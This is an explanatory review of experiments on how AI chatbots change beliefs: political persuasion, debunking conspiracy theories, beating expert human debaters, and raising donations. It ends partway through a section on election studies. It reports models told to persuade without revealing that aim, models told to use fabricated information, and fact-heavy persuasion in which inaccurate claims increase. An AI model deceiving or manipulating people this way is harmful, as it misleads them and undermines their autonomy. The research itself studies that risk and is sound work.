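# Do persuasive AI models gain their power from reading a person's replies? In-conversation adaptation compared with information volume and training

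## What counts as feedback inside a persuasive conversation

AI persuasion is the use of artificial intelligence to change what a person believes, prefers or intends to do. Most of these systems are language models, which learn from very large collections of text to predict how a passage continues and can therefore hold a conversation on almost any subject. Researchers have tested their persuasiveness on subjects including government policy and conspiracy theories, generally in one of two formats. The person either reads a static message, which is a fixed text they cannot reply to, or talks with the model over several turns, each made up of one message from the person and the model's answer.

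The persuader, here usually a language model, is the party trying to change a belief, and the persuadee is the person who holds it. A model's persuasiveness in conversation has several competing explanations. It may come from answering what the persuadee has just written, from simply delivering more information, or from training on records of which earlier messages changed minds. All of these could be partly true, which makes them hard to tell apart.

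Suppose a model is trying to persuade a woman in Leeds that the police should use live facial recognition in public places. It opens with the usual argument that wanted offenders pass through busy stations every day and no officer can watch every camera. She replies that she doesn't doubt it catches people, but officers stopped her brother twice last year because he looks like somebody else, and she asks who puts that right when the machine makes a mistake. More arrest figures would not persuade her now. If anything does, it will be an explanation of what happens after a false match: whether an officer compares the faces before approaching anyone, how an innocent man can complain, and how long the police keep his picture.

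The writer of a static message would have had to guess her objection. They might well have mentioned wrongful stops, since many people worry about them, but only in a sentence alongside privacy and cost, and most of the text would have addressed objections she does not hold.

Here the model can use in-conversation adaptation, which means changing what it writes next because of what the persuadee has replied. This needs no new training. A language model produces each message from the text of the conversation so far, so the sentence about the brother becomes part of the input for the next message. The model's weights (the numbers set in training that determine its output) stay the same, so the next persuadee talks to the same model. Whether a model makes good use of such a sentence is a separate question that needs its own evidence.

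Personalization, which is easy to confuse with adaptation, means fitting messages to facts the persuader has about a person before the conversation starts, such as age, party or a view stated on a form. Even a static message, which cannot adapt to replies, can be personalized.

### Three signals that share a name

The word "feedback" covers three different signals in this setting, and they reach different parties at different times.

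The model receives the person's reply immediately, but the reply is free-form and partial. It contains only what the person chose to type, which may be their real objection or a polite "fair point". It also comes without a score, so the model can only infer from its content and tone how far the last message moved the person, if at all.

The persuadee does give a score after the chat by rating their attitude on a scale, and researchers compare that rating with other people's. But the rating comes too late to shape any message in the conversation.

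Ratings can, however, become a training signal. With enough conversations whose outcomes they know, developers can adjust a model's weights towards the kind of message that worked. They can also leave the model unchanged and build a reward model, which predicts how persuasive a reply will be, to choose among several candidate replies. Both methods are called training-time optimization. Any gain appears in later conversations, mostly with other people.

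If persuasive power comes from a person's replies, anyone who can run a model with frozen weights already has it. If it comes from training, it is limited by access to outcome data, which gives the advantage to whoever can collect thousands of rated conversations.

### The standard experiment

The usual experiment measures people's attitudes, exposes some of them to a persuader, and measures again. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, did this on what they believed was the largest scale so far. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute (a government body) and several universities, ran three online experiments between December 2024 and May 2025 with 76,977 UK adults recruited through Prolific, a paid survey platform.

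Participants first had to write a few sentences about one thing they would change about the world and why. The study excluded people who could not give a coherent answer. This filter is sensible for a study of conversation, but it limits the sample to people willing to type.

Each participant then got one political issue at random. The first round used ten policy positions from YouGov polls, for example that the UK should reach net zero carbon emissions by 2050 even if food, fuel and housing cost more. Later rounds used another 697, for a total of 707. Participants rated their position on three items, each from 0 to 100: how far they supported the policy, whether it was a bad idea (scored in reverse), and whether it would have good consequences. Before any persuasion began, participants in every group also explained the reasons for their view in a text box.

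The experiments then assigned participants at random, most of them to a conversation with a language model. The conversation lasted 2 to 10 turns, and participants could leave after the second turn without losing their fee. The model's instructions were to win the person over to the assigned position without revealing that aim, and to strengthen the agreement of anyone who already agreed. Each model also received one of eight strategies. One told it to lead with facts and evidence. Another, "deep canvassing", told it to draw out the person's views and listen before arguing. Five others relied on storytelling, social norms, the person's moral values, debating technique, or a free mixture of all of these, and the last told the model to be as persuasive as it could. Seven of the eight strategies also told the model to stay flexible enough to respond to the user's own statements and questions.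 The experiments varied much of what the model brought to the conversation, but the model could always respond to what the person said.

In the first and third experiments only, a smaller group read a static message of about 200 words that OpenAI's GPT-4o or GPT-4.5 wrote in support of the assigned position. The control group received no political persuasion. Most of its members chatted with a model about a neutral topic such as dogs, cats or phones, but in the first experiment a fifth of them read a non-political text instead.

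Finally everyone rated the issue again on the same three items, explained any change, and scored the exchange for enjoyment, learning, strength of argument and the feeling that the other side understood them. The persuasive effect is the difference between the groups at this point:

persuasive effect = average final attitude of the persuaded group − average final attitude of the control group

Effects are measured in percentage points (pp) on the 0–100 scale. For example, if both groups start at 50, and the persuaded group ends at 61 and the control group at 52, the effect is 9 pp. The control group's 2-point change is subtracted because people's answers drift a little when they answer the same question twice. The researchers also adjust for each participant's starting attitude, which makes the estimate more precise. Since the effect is an average, it gives little information about any single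 conversation. An effect of 9 pp could mean that nearly everyone moved slightly or that a minority moved a lot.

*Science* published the study later in 2025 as *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, with the same three experiments, 19 models, 707 issues and 76,977 participations. In the accepted manuscript, Hackenburg and colleagues count 42,357 different people, who took part about 1.8 times each on average. The University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025) gives the larger figure as "nearly 77,000 UK participants". Random assignment within each experiment still keeps the groups comparable, but anyone who came back for a later experiment had already read a debriefing that explained the purpose of the earlier one.

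The same study also turned ratings into a training signal. Hackenburg and colleagues took 56,283 conversations from their first experiment and cut each into partial conversations (the first turn, the first two turns, and so on). They then trained a version of GPT-4o to predict, from each part, how persuasive the whole conversation would be. To keep this reward model from fitting its data too closely, they also had it predict other things, including the persuadee's next reply and whether the persuadee had given the latest message a thumbs up. In the later experiments, a model wrote 12 or 20 candidate replies at each turn, and the participant received the one the reward model scored highest.

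This arrangement mixes two of the signals. The reward model scores each candidate message using everything the current persuadee has written, so its choice depends on that person's replies. But it learned which messages work from other people's ratings. A gain from reward modelling is therefore a gain from training, though part of it may be better adaptation to the current persuadee.

### Where a conversation and a static message differ

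A conversation with a model differs from a static message in four ways that matter here.

- The persuader learns the persuadee's starting reasons. In the invented case this is the brother. Personalization can supply the same thing to a static message, provided that somebody asked for the reasons beforehand.
- The persuader can answer replies. This goes beyond knowing the starting reasons, because some objections arise only in response to the persuader's own arguments. If the model tells the woman that an officer checks every match, she may reply that an officer stood there both times her brother was stopped. No form filled in beforehand could contain that.
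- The persuader delivers more content over more time. The static message in the Levers study ran to about 200 words, while the political conversations lasted 7 turns and 9 minutes on average. Two terms help here. Throughput is how much text a persuader can produce, and how fast; *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) proposes it as the likely source of the models' edge over human persuaders. Information density is the number of fact-checkable claims that a persuader makes in one conversation. The name misleads slightly, since it is a total and not a rate: a longer conversation can have a higher information density without any single message being denser.
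- The persuadee does some of the thinking, by writing. Someone who has to type an answer must work out what they think, and may notice a weak point in their own case or find a better defence of it. Either could happen even if the model's replies were poor.

A chat differs from a text in all four factors. If the people who chatted end up further along the scale, any one of the four or a combination could be responsible, and the size of the gap doesn't show which.

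The Levers design helps a little to separate the effect of having a person's reasons from the other differences between a conversation and a static message. For half of the participants, in both the static group and the political chats, the model received the person's starting attitude and written reasons in advance. In that half, the model has the person's reasons from the start in both formats, so only the other differences remain. In the other half, the model can learn those reasons only through chat.

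Other designs control the amount of content. In *Games That Teach, Chats That Convince* (2026), the chatbot presents a predefined list of facts about recycling or public transit, at most one per turn, and participants can end the session only after it has covered them all. The chat therefore delivers a set number of facts whatever the person types. A static text built on the same list would match it for facts, but not for time or the chance to reply.

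To isolate the effect of adapting to a person's replies, an experiment needs a yoked control, a comparison group whose members chat as usual but receive messages that the model wrote in answer to somebody else. The facts, the length and the effort of writing stay roughly the same, but the messages no longer depend on what the person writes. Some of these messages will look odd because they answer points the reader never made. This incoherence may make them less persuasive, which would make responsiveness look more valuable than it is. None of the three Levers experiments included such a group.

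## The view that answering a person's own reasons persuades

The case for in-conversation adaptation draws most on research into conspiracy theories, which explain events as the secret work of powerful plotters. Psychologists often cite belief in these theories as a typical example of resistance to evidence. The usual explanation is that believers have a motive to ignore contrary evidence because the theory gives them something, such as a sense of control, certainty or being special. If that is right, even a rebuttal tailored to the person should achieve little.

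Earlier interventions against conspiracy belief had only modest success, with an average effect of 0.16 standard deviations over 273 estimates in a meta-analysis cited by Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. They suspected that the rebuttals were at fault. Committed believers tend to know a lot about their theory, even if much of it is wrong, and a sceptic who knows less loses the argument. Believers also have different reasons for their beliefs. One man might blame the CIA for President Kennedy's death because of the path of a bullet, and another because of something a relative in the army told him. A leaflet about ballistics gives the second man no reason to change his mind. According to an article from MIT Sloan, the business school where two of the three researchers worked, a debunker who hasn't heard a believer's particular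 arguments has no answers ready.

A language model looked like a way round this because it has wide knowledge and can use it to address the evidence a particular believer cites. The hypothesis relies on both abilities, but the experiment compared a chat that used both with a chat that used neither, so a positive result could not show which mattered more.

### What the experiment did

Costello and colleagues ran two main experiments between January and March 2024 with American adults recruited online. As in the Levers study, participants first had to pass a short writing test.

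In the first experiment, participants rated 15 well-known conspiracy theories from 0 ("definitely false") to 100 ("definitely true"). After an unrelated task, they described in their own words a significant conspiracy theory they found credible. They then gave the specific evidence or events that had led them to believe it and explained how they reconciled that evidence with the accepted explanation. GPT-4 Turbo, then OpenAI's most advanced model, condensed these answers into one sentence, which the participant rated on the same scale. Each participant therefore supplied the belief that the researchers would later test them on. The analysis excluded anyone who had not named a real conspiracy theory, who rated their own theory below 50, or who said the summary was inaccurate.

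A random 60% of participants then discussed their theory with GPT-4 Turbo. The remaining 40%, the control group, chatted with the model about the American medical system, their experiences with firefighters, or whether dogs are better than cats. All participants knew they were talking to an AI. In the debunking group, the model's instructions contained the person's theory, their reasons for believing it, their rating, and an order to "very effectively persuade" them out of it. The person's written reasons were also the first message of the conversation, so that the model would begin by answering them.

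Participants then exchanged three rounds of messages with the model, which took 8.4 minutes on average. The researchers set no limit on the length of the model's messages, and many were hundreds of words long, with headings and lists. Afterwards, participants rated the one-sentence summary and the 15 listed theories again. The researchers recontacted them 10 days and 2 months later for the same ratings.

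In the second experiment, the researchers dropped the opening list of 15 conspiracy theories because reading it might have suggested some of them to participants. Instead, they defined a conspiracy theory and asked participants whether they found any compelling. They also disabled pasting to stop people from having a chatbot write their answers.

### The original results

The figures here are those Costello and colleagues originally reported, before the correction described below. The persuasive effect was 16.8 pp (95% confidence interval 13.8 to 19.7) in the first experiment and 12.3 pp (10.1 to 14.7) in the second. The widely quoted "20%" is the same result in relative terms, because belief in the debunking group fell by about a fifth of its starting value in each experiment. A person who drops from 80 to 64 has moved 16 pp and lost 20% of their belief, but still thinks the theory is probably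 true. Most of the debunking group did not end below the midpoint of the scale. In the first experiment, 27.4% did, compared with 2.4% of the control group.

Writing out their reasons could by itself distort the rating people give next. Costello and colleagues checked for this with 303 participants whose own theory closely matched an item they had rated on the opening list, before writing anything. The effect on that item was 12.0 percentage points.

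The reduction also lasted. Average belief in the debunking group did not change significantly between the end of the chat and either follow-up. The estimated shifts were 0.63 percentage points after 10 days and 0.03 points after 2 months. About a third of participants had dropped out by the second follow-up, but dropouts in the debunking group had started with about the same level of belief as those who stayed. The effect was still 12.7 points when the researchers assumed that people who missed the follow-up had returned to their original belief.

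The effect was smaller but still present among committed believers. It was 5.8 pp among people who called the theory extremely important to their view of the world and 9.1 pp among those who believed nearly everything on the opening list. One participant, a believer in the Illuminati, wrote that it was "the very first time I have gotten a response that made real, logical, sense".

The researchers took all this as a challenge to the theory that conspiracy beliefs survive because they meet psychological needs. Robbie Sutton, a psychologist at the University of Kent, disagreed in Science News' *Talking to a chatbot may weaken someone's belief in conspiracy theories*. He called the study an important step forward, but he thinks the longings that led people to such beliefs remain after the chat. The experiment provides a little evidence against his view. Average belief in the listed theories that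 the chat had not covered fell by 3.1 pp in the debunking group and rose by 1.6 pp in the control group, whereas one might expect people to cling harder to other theories if the need remained untouched. Two months later, the debunking group's average was still 2.5 pp below its starting point. These drops are small, so Sutton may still be right.

### The expression of concern and the corrected data

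In February 2026 the study won the Newcomb Cleveland Prize of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, which publishes *Science*. In June the journal attached an expression of concern to the paper, a notice that warns readers of possible problems while editors look into them. The authors had reported the problems themselves a month earlier, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*.

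*Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* (Phelan, 2026) gives two reasons why some of the 2024 article's exact values were hard for others to reproduce. The published analysis code inconsistently applied the article's rules for deciding which participants to include, and an error in merging code added extra rows to the public dataset. The authors sent *Science* a corrected analysis that started again from the raw data, and they reported that its results matched the originals in direction, statistical significance and substantive size. The journal was still evaluating their account at that point.

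The author manuscript contains at least one mismatch of this kind. Its abstract gives 2,190 believers, but its methods section lists 774 in the first experiment and 1,553 in the second, a total of 2,327.

On 29 September 2026 the authors posted a corrected version of their public data, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. It has 748 people who passed screening in the first experiment and 1,346 in the second. Of these 2,094 people, 2,044 rated their belief both before and after the chat. The accompanying summary still reports that belief fell by about 20% and that the effect remained after two months. It does not give updated percentage-point effects for each experiment, so 16.8 and 12.3 are the original figures and may have shifted when the sample changed.

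The errors concerned who counted as a participant, which could matter a lot if the wrongly included people had responded differently from the rest. But Brendan Nyhan, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the results in two experiments of their own. The original authors had also found an effect of 11.0 pp in a sample from Lucid, a supplier whose survey-takers tend to be less attentive. The general finding, that a short chat of this kind lowers conspiracy belief by more than 10 pp, therefore does not depend on the disputed files.

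### How much believers' reasons differ

The claim that canned rebuttals fail to address a believer's own reasons depends on believers having different reasons. The best count of those reasons comes from *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, by Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, including Costello, Pennycook and Rand. The study was published by the Anti-Defamation League, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism. In January 2025 the team recruited 1,224 American adults who endorsed at least one of six antisemitic conspiracy theories, and asked them to describe their belief and the evidence for it.

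The researchers then counted the separate claims people made. The "Great Replacement", in this study the theory that Jews are deliberately replacing white Christians with other groups, was the subject for 112 participants. Among the 35 claims they made most often, only one came from more than 20 people, and ten came from a single person each. Of all the claims supporting that theory, 60% were each made by only one participant. The share was lower for the other theories, at 53% for the idea that Israeli operatives were behind the attacks of 11 September 2001, 48% for the idea that accounts of the Holocaust are exaggerated, and 31% for theories about the financier George Soros and the Rothschild banking family.

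These figures support the premise, with limits. A fixed text covering every reason would be very long, and most of it would be irrelevant to any one reader. But 40% of the claims about the Great Replacement and 69% of those about Soros and the Rothschilds came from more than one person, so a well-researched static message could address many of them. The counts also depend on how finely the researchers divided claims. Two people who misread the same census table in different ways might need only one answer. A debunker can also weaken a belief without refuting every claim, if the belief rests mainly on a few of them.

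The experiment used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead of an OpenAI model. It compared three groups: a debunking chat, a chat about the pros and cons of working from home, and a short statement, without arguments, that the person's belief had been identified as a dangerous conspiracy theory. The debunking chat lowered belief by 13.1 percentage points more than the unrelated chat and by 9.3 points more than the statement. The comparison with the statement is useful because people sometimes give researchers the answer they seem to want. Participants who read that their belief was dangerous could guess that answer, yet their belief fell much less than the debunking group's.

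The effect was less durable than in 2024. About five weeks later, 896 of the participants returned. On the measure Rabb and colleagues prefer, which uses each person's immediate change to predict their later change, 49% of the original effect remained. In the raw averages, 80% of the drop remained. Belief in the debunking group went from 82.3 before the chat to 67.4 just after it and 70.3 at the follow-up. Rabb and colleagues attribute most of the difference between the two percentages to the control group, whose belief also declined in the meantime.

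The study had no group that read a good general rebuttal. It therefore shows that people's reasons vary a great deal and that a chat which answers them works, but not that a text which ignored those differences would have done worse. In a later study of conspiracy theories about breaking news events, researchers compared a chat with a 15-item fact sheet, as New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* describes.

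### Which part of the chat does the work

In *Just the facts* (2025), Costello, Pennycook and Rand tested which features of the debunking chat with GPT-4 reduce belief. They assigned 1,297 people to eight versions of the chat, each with some feature changed. Most of the changes made little difference. Belief still fell when participants knew that the AI was trying to change their minds, when the researchers asked them to debate it, when the AI kept its answers concise, and when it offered factual information without otherwise trying to persuade. The researchers found no effect in only one version, in which they told the model to persuade without presenting any counterevidence.

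That failure is a problem for the simplest form of the adaptation view. Without counterevidence, the model could still tailor each message to the person's replies. It could ask questions, show understanding, point out a contradiction, or appeal to something the person cared about, but it produced no measurable change in belief. Responding to the person was therefore not enough on its own, at least for GPT-4 and this kind of belief.

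The authors conclude that the chats work by giving factual counterarguments that address the specific reasons people hold their beliefs. Their results give stronger support for the role of facts than for the role of tailoring them to the person. Removing the facts eliminated the effect, but none of the variations named in their summary kept the facts while removing their fit to the person's reasons. The closest was a version that only offered information, and even there the model could choose information relevant to what the person believed. Two other results suggest that evidence matters. Reasoning-based tactics were the only ones that significantly accounted for the change in belief, and participants who felt persuaded overwhelmingly credited the AI's rational, evidence-focused approach.

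The 2024 data contain a similar pattern. In the second experiment, GPT-4 Turbo graded how plausible each participant's theory was. For the least plausible theories, about 30% of the total, the original effect was 16.3 pp. For a mixed group that included some true claims, it was 5.5 pp and not statistically significant. About 1% of participants had named a plot that really happened, such as MK Ultra, the CIA's mind-control programme. Their belief rose by 6.5 pp relative to the control group, but so few people were in this category that the confidence interval ran from a fall of 39 pp to a rise of 52 pp, so the estimate means very little. All these people had the same kind of tailored conversation, but the chat had less effect when there was less evidence against the theory, so any benefit from tailoring depended on good counterevidence.

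A professional fact-checker reviewed 128 claims that the model made in a set of representative conversations and rated 127 true and one misleading.

Knowing that they are talking to an AI might also make people easier to persuade. They might lower their guard because a machine has no political party and no neighbours to impress, or they might find it easier to admit doubt to one. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) tested this with 955 people in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*. Half of the groups were meant to believe they were chatting with an expert, and the others knew it was an AI. The researchers also varied whether GPT-4o wrote in a neutral or a more human-like style. Participants who could not name a conspiracy theory instead gave another belief that most experts would reject, such as a pseudoscientific one.

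Neither the label nor the style made a significant difference. Belief fell by about 10 pp among those who had named a conspiracy theory and by about 5 pp among the others. These are before-and-after changes, since every group had a debunking chat and there was no unrelated chat for comparison. The test of the label is also somewhat weak, because the researchers wrote "expert" and never "human". Judging by the comments participants in the expert groups left at the end, 45% had clearly taken the expert for a person, while 21% suspected an AI. Leaving out the suspicious participants did not change the result. More people quit in the expert groups (47.5% against 42.7%), but the result also held when the researchers assumed that nobody who quit had changed their mind.

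The source of a message can matter. In the 2024 experiments, people who trusted AI more changed their beliefs more. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, a later experiment, also compared AI and human labels, and its full title ends "not because of but despite being perceived as AI", which suggests that the AI label made the chats less persuasive there. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* also gives its result in its title. None of these findings supports the idea that the chats succeed because people defer to a machine, so the explanation still has to come from what the model writes.

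### How much of the tailoring needed a reply

The main problem with using this research as evidence for in-conversation adaptation is that the model received the participant's reasons before it wrote its first message. The participant had already described the theory, listed the evidence for it and rated how strongly they believed it, and Costello and colleagues put all of that into the model's instructions. This is personalization, as if the model had known about the Leeds woman's brother before the conversation began.

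A one-off letter based on the same two text boxes would be as well tailored as the model's first message. The 2024 study's argument against canned rebuttals therefore supports learning a person's reasons, but it does not show whether the learning has to happen in dialogue.

A defender of the adaptation view can answer that believers may hold back their best evidence until the model has dismissed their weaker points, and that the model could address that evidence from the second round on. Whether this made much difference depends on how belief changed from one round to the next. Personalization on its own has an uncertain record in debate experiments. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Author Correction*, found that GPT-4's advantage from knowing facts about its opponent was not statistically significant after they fixed a calculation error (*P* = 0.07). But an opponent's own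 reasons are more directly useful for an argument than such facts.

The 2024 experiments cannot show how belief changed from round to round, because participants rated their belief only before and after the whole chat. The corrected data record how much each side wrote and which strategies the model used in each round, but not belief. The original 16.8 pp change could have come almost entirely from the model's first answer, or the first answer could have failed and the later ones succeeded.

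The researchers could have improved the design simply by ending each chat at random after one, two or three rounds and comparing the groups. Asking for a rating after every round would have been easier, but a person who has just typed "75" may feel bound to stay near that number.

The only hint of how much the third round added comes from comparing separate studies. Boissin and colleagues gave people two rounds, where the 2024 team had used three, and they also recruited through Lucid. Their participants' belief in conspiracy theories fell by about 10 percentage points, close to the 11.0 points in the earlier Lucid sample. If the third round had added much, one would expect a bigger gap. However, the two studies used different models and ran at different times, and only the earlier one subtracted a control group, so the comparison is weak evidence that the third round added little. It can't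 show what the second round added, because both studies included it.

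## The view that the volume of information persuades

The long messages that lowered conspiracy belief in 2024 each answered one believer's reasons, but they may have worked because they contained so much evidence. A language model can produce relevant facts faster than any person can type them, and most people have never heard most of those facts. If some facts change minds, a persuader who delivers more of them should change more minds. On this view, a conversation helps mainly by keeping the person reading, and the person's replies do little more than prompt the model for more facts.

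If that is right, any change that adds claims should make a persuader more persuasive to almost anyone, and cutting claims should make it less persuasive even when it can still read and answer every reply.

### Instructions to use facts

In the Levers study, Hackenburg and colleagues assigned the eight strategies at random, so differences in persuasion between them come from the instructions. Models told to lead with facts and evidence had a persuasive effect of 10.60 pp, 27% more than the 8.34 pp for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. The next-best strategy beat the basic instruction by only 1.37 pp.

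Deep canvassing and appeals to the person's own moral values did significantly worse than the basic instruction, although both strategies depend on the person being persuaded. This is some evidence against the adaptation view, but a model that asks questions in its first turns has fewer turns left for arguments.

Giving models information about the person beforehand added little. Hackenburg and colleagues tried several ways of supplying the person's attitudes, reasons and background, and the average gain in persuasion was 0.43 percentage points. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) also found, in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, that messages customized to the reader were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

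Hackenburg and colleagues measured information density by having GPT-4o pick out every fact-checkable claim in about 91,000 persuasive conversations, 466,769 claims in all. Two professional fact-checkers did the same for a sample of 198 messages, and their counts correlated strongly with GPT-4o's (r = 0.87). Across the eight strategies, those that led to more claims also tended to persuade more (r = 0.76), and each extra claim was associated with 0.30 percentage points more persuasion. This slope is fairly precise (95% interval 0.23 to 0.38), but the correlation is much less certain (0.05 to 0.99).

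The pattern also appeared within single models. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation under the facts instruction and fewer than 10 under the other instructions. The facts instruction increased both persuasiveness and the number of claims more for that version and GPT-4.5 than for an older GPT-4o. Even reward modelling increased the number of claims where it increased persuasion.

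The researchers also estimated how much of the variation in persuasion the number of claims could explain. They predicted the average number of claims for each combination of model, training, instruction and personalization, then compared how well that number predicted people's final attitudes with the best prediction they could make from the combinations directly. The number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasive effect across the combinations, and 75% among models that companies such as OpenAI and xAI had already trained for conversation. The 44% figure also covers small open models that the researchers had tuned themselves, some of which may have persuaded poorly for reasons unrelated to facts.

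### The cost in accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues had a version of GPT-4o with web search rate the accuracy of every fact-checkable claim from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100, and 81% scored above 50. But accuracy tended to fall when models made more claims. Under the facts instruction, 62% of the March 2025 GPT-4o's claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other instructions. For GPT-4.5, the figures were 56% and 70% in one experiment and 72% and 82% in another.

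The researchers also looked at 500 conversations from the combinations that a statistical model predicted to be most persuasive. The persuasive effect in these conversations was 15.9 percentage points. They averaged 22.1 claims, against 5.6 across the study, and 29.7% of the claims were inaccurate, against 16.0%.

False claims might be more persuasive because an invented statistic can suit an argument better than a real one. To test this, the researchers told one model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, to use fabricated information. It was 0.73 percentage points less persuasive than the same model with the ordinary facts instruction, a difference that was not statistically significant. But the test was weak, because the model's share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. The comparison across all conditions is better evidence. Conditions with more inaccurate claims were no more persuasive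 once the researchers adjusted for the total number of claims.

"It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," David Rand, who co-wrote the Levers study, says in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. Most likely, a model told to keep producing facts runs short of good ones and adds doubtful ones, which persuadees seem to give much the same weight. In a later study that compared AI with human persuaders, the share of false claims in a conversation had almost no correlation (r = 0.05) with the persuadee's sense that their partner had lied or made things up.

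### A contest with expert humans

The Levers study compared AI systems with one another. If volume matters most, a model should also beat people who argue very well but type more slowly. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg and a partly different team describe four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 persuadees. The team preregistered all four, recording its plans before collecting data.

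The first three experiments used ten UK policy positions and much the same procedure as the Levers study, except that the persuader could be a human or a model and nobody told persuadees which. The median conversation lasted 6 turns and 14 minutes. All the models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, had the facts instruction that worked best in the Levers study.

The human persuaders were 132 ordinary people from Prolific, 87 of the best performers in a four-round persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants, 56 elite debaters, and 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the ten issues by vote, did about eight hours of paid research on them, and could win a prize of up to £1,000 on top of a bonus for each conversation.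 The canvassers had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers.

| Human persuaders | Number | Persuasive effect | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Prolific workers | 132 | 4.7 pp | 8.2 pp |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 pp | 5.6 pp |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 pp | 4.6 pp |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 pp | 5.9 pp |

The AI's lead over each group was statistically significant, though most of the effect of both AI and humans had faded when the team recontacted the people they had tried to persuade months later. Even the most persuasive human across the first two experiments had an estimated effect of 9.9 percentage points, below the AI average of 13.9.

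The AI's lead also held across very different kinds of people, as the volume view would predict. It was significant in 45 of the 49 subgroups that the researchers defined by demographic, political and psychological traits. The lead was larger among people who knew little about the issue (7.0 pp) than among those who knew a lot (5.4 pp), which makes sense if the AI persuades mainly by supplying facts that people haven't heard. It was also larger among people who initially disagreed, but they had more room to shift toward the AI's position.

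### Coaching the debaters

In the second experiment, the team tried to close the gap by helping the humans. Forty-three of the debaters returned for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. They could argue with the AI that had beaten them and read its instructions. They could also open any of their earlier conversations to see how far it had moved the persuadee and what the AI would have written at any point.

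After coaching, the debaters wrote messages that were 19% longer and made about 1.6 more fact-checkable claims per conversation, a rise of 54%. But their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 pp, which was not significant (95% interval −0.5 to 2.5). At 9.7 pp, they were still the most persuasive group of humans in the study. The AI's lead over them was 4.1 pp, down from 6.0 pp before coaching. The 6.0 pp figure is higher than the 4.6 pp in the table because here the team compared each group only with AI conversations from the same experiment.

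This result roughly fits the volume view. At the Levers rate of 0.30 percentage points per claim, 1.6 extra claims would add about half a point. The debaters could see what the AI did and copy some of it, but they could not write 300 words in a second. Another explanation, less favorable to the volume view, is that eight hours isn't long enough for people to learn much from records of what persuaded whom.

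### Slowing the AI down

The team also tried to close the gap by limiting the AI. In the first experiment, the debaters' messages averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds to write, while the AI's averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second. So in the second experiment, some persuadees talked to an AI whose messages were about as long as a debater's and took about as long to arrive.

Delaying a message is simple, but models follow instructions about length only loosely. Some ran over and others fell short, so the researchers reset the target every day:

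next target = (E − p × M) / (1 − p)

Here E is the average length they wanted, M is the model's average so far, and p is the share of conversations they had already collected. For example, if they wanted 51 words and the model had averaged 60 over the first half of the conversations, the next target would be (51 − 30) / 0.5 = 42 words. Messages of that length in the second half would bring the overall average down to 51. The actual average at the end of the experiment was 55 words.

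The limit cut the number of claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and the AI's lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 pp to 0.0 pp (95% interval −1.7 to 1.6). Conversations were about as long as before, at 6.4 turns compared with 6.5 without the limit, so the models still received about as many replies. This is the strongest result for the volume view because the researchers assigned the limit at random. But the limit affected more than the number of claims, since a 55-word message also leaves less room to answer what the persuadee has written.

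Persuadees' ratings of their partner fell most on the items about information. Ratings for strength of argument and for how much they had learned each fell by about 11.8 points on a 100-point scale. Ratings for feeling understood fell by 6.8 points and for enjoyment by 6.4, while persuadees rated the slowed AI 7.5 points more human.

The team also plotted the number of claims, on a logarithmic scale, against persuasive effect for 13 groups of human and AI persuaders. On this scale, going from 5 claims to 10 counts the same as going from 10 to 20. A line through the points explained 89% of the differences between groups, or 75% when the team counted only accurate claims. The number of claims also predicted persuasion better than the number of words did.

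Some of the gap in speed came from the experiment's rules. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to keep AI-written text out of the human conversations, and the human persuaders could not type while they waited for a reply. A campaign worker with a folder of prepared answers would be faster, so the AI's lead over that worker might be smaller.

### Asking for money

Changing someone's opinion in a survey doesn't mean they will act on it. In an earlier study, members of the same team found that conversations dense with information were less effective at getting people to take real political action. The fourth experiment therefore measured donations. The people being persuaded received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after a conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and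 2023.

The AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence over the control group, and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence. More people gave after talking to the AI, and those who gave donated larger amounts.

This experiment supports the volume view less than the others do. The AI had instructions to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves, so information probably helped, but the experiment did not include a slowed-down AI. Persuadees rated the AI above the canvassers on all seven techniques the team asked about. Facts about the effect of a donation showed only the third-largest gap (10.3 points), behind forming a concrete plan to give (15.0 points) and building up from a small commitment to a larger one (12.6 points).

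### Voters and models without facts

If facts persuade, a model barred from using them should be much less persuasive. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) tested this during two elections. The Canadian experiment ran in the week before the federal election of April 2025 and the Polish one in the two weeks before the presidential election that May, according to Science in Poland. The analyses covered 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles.

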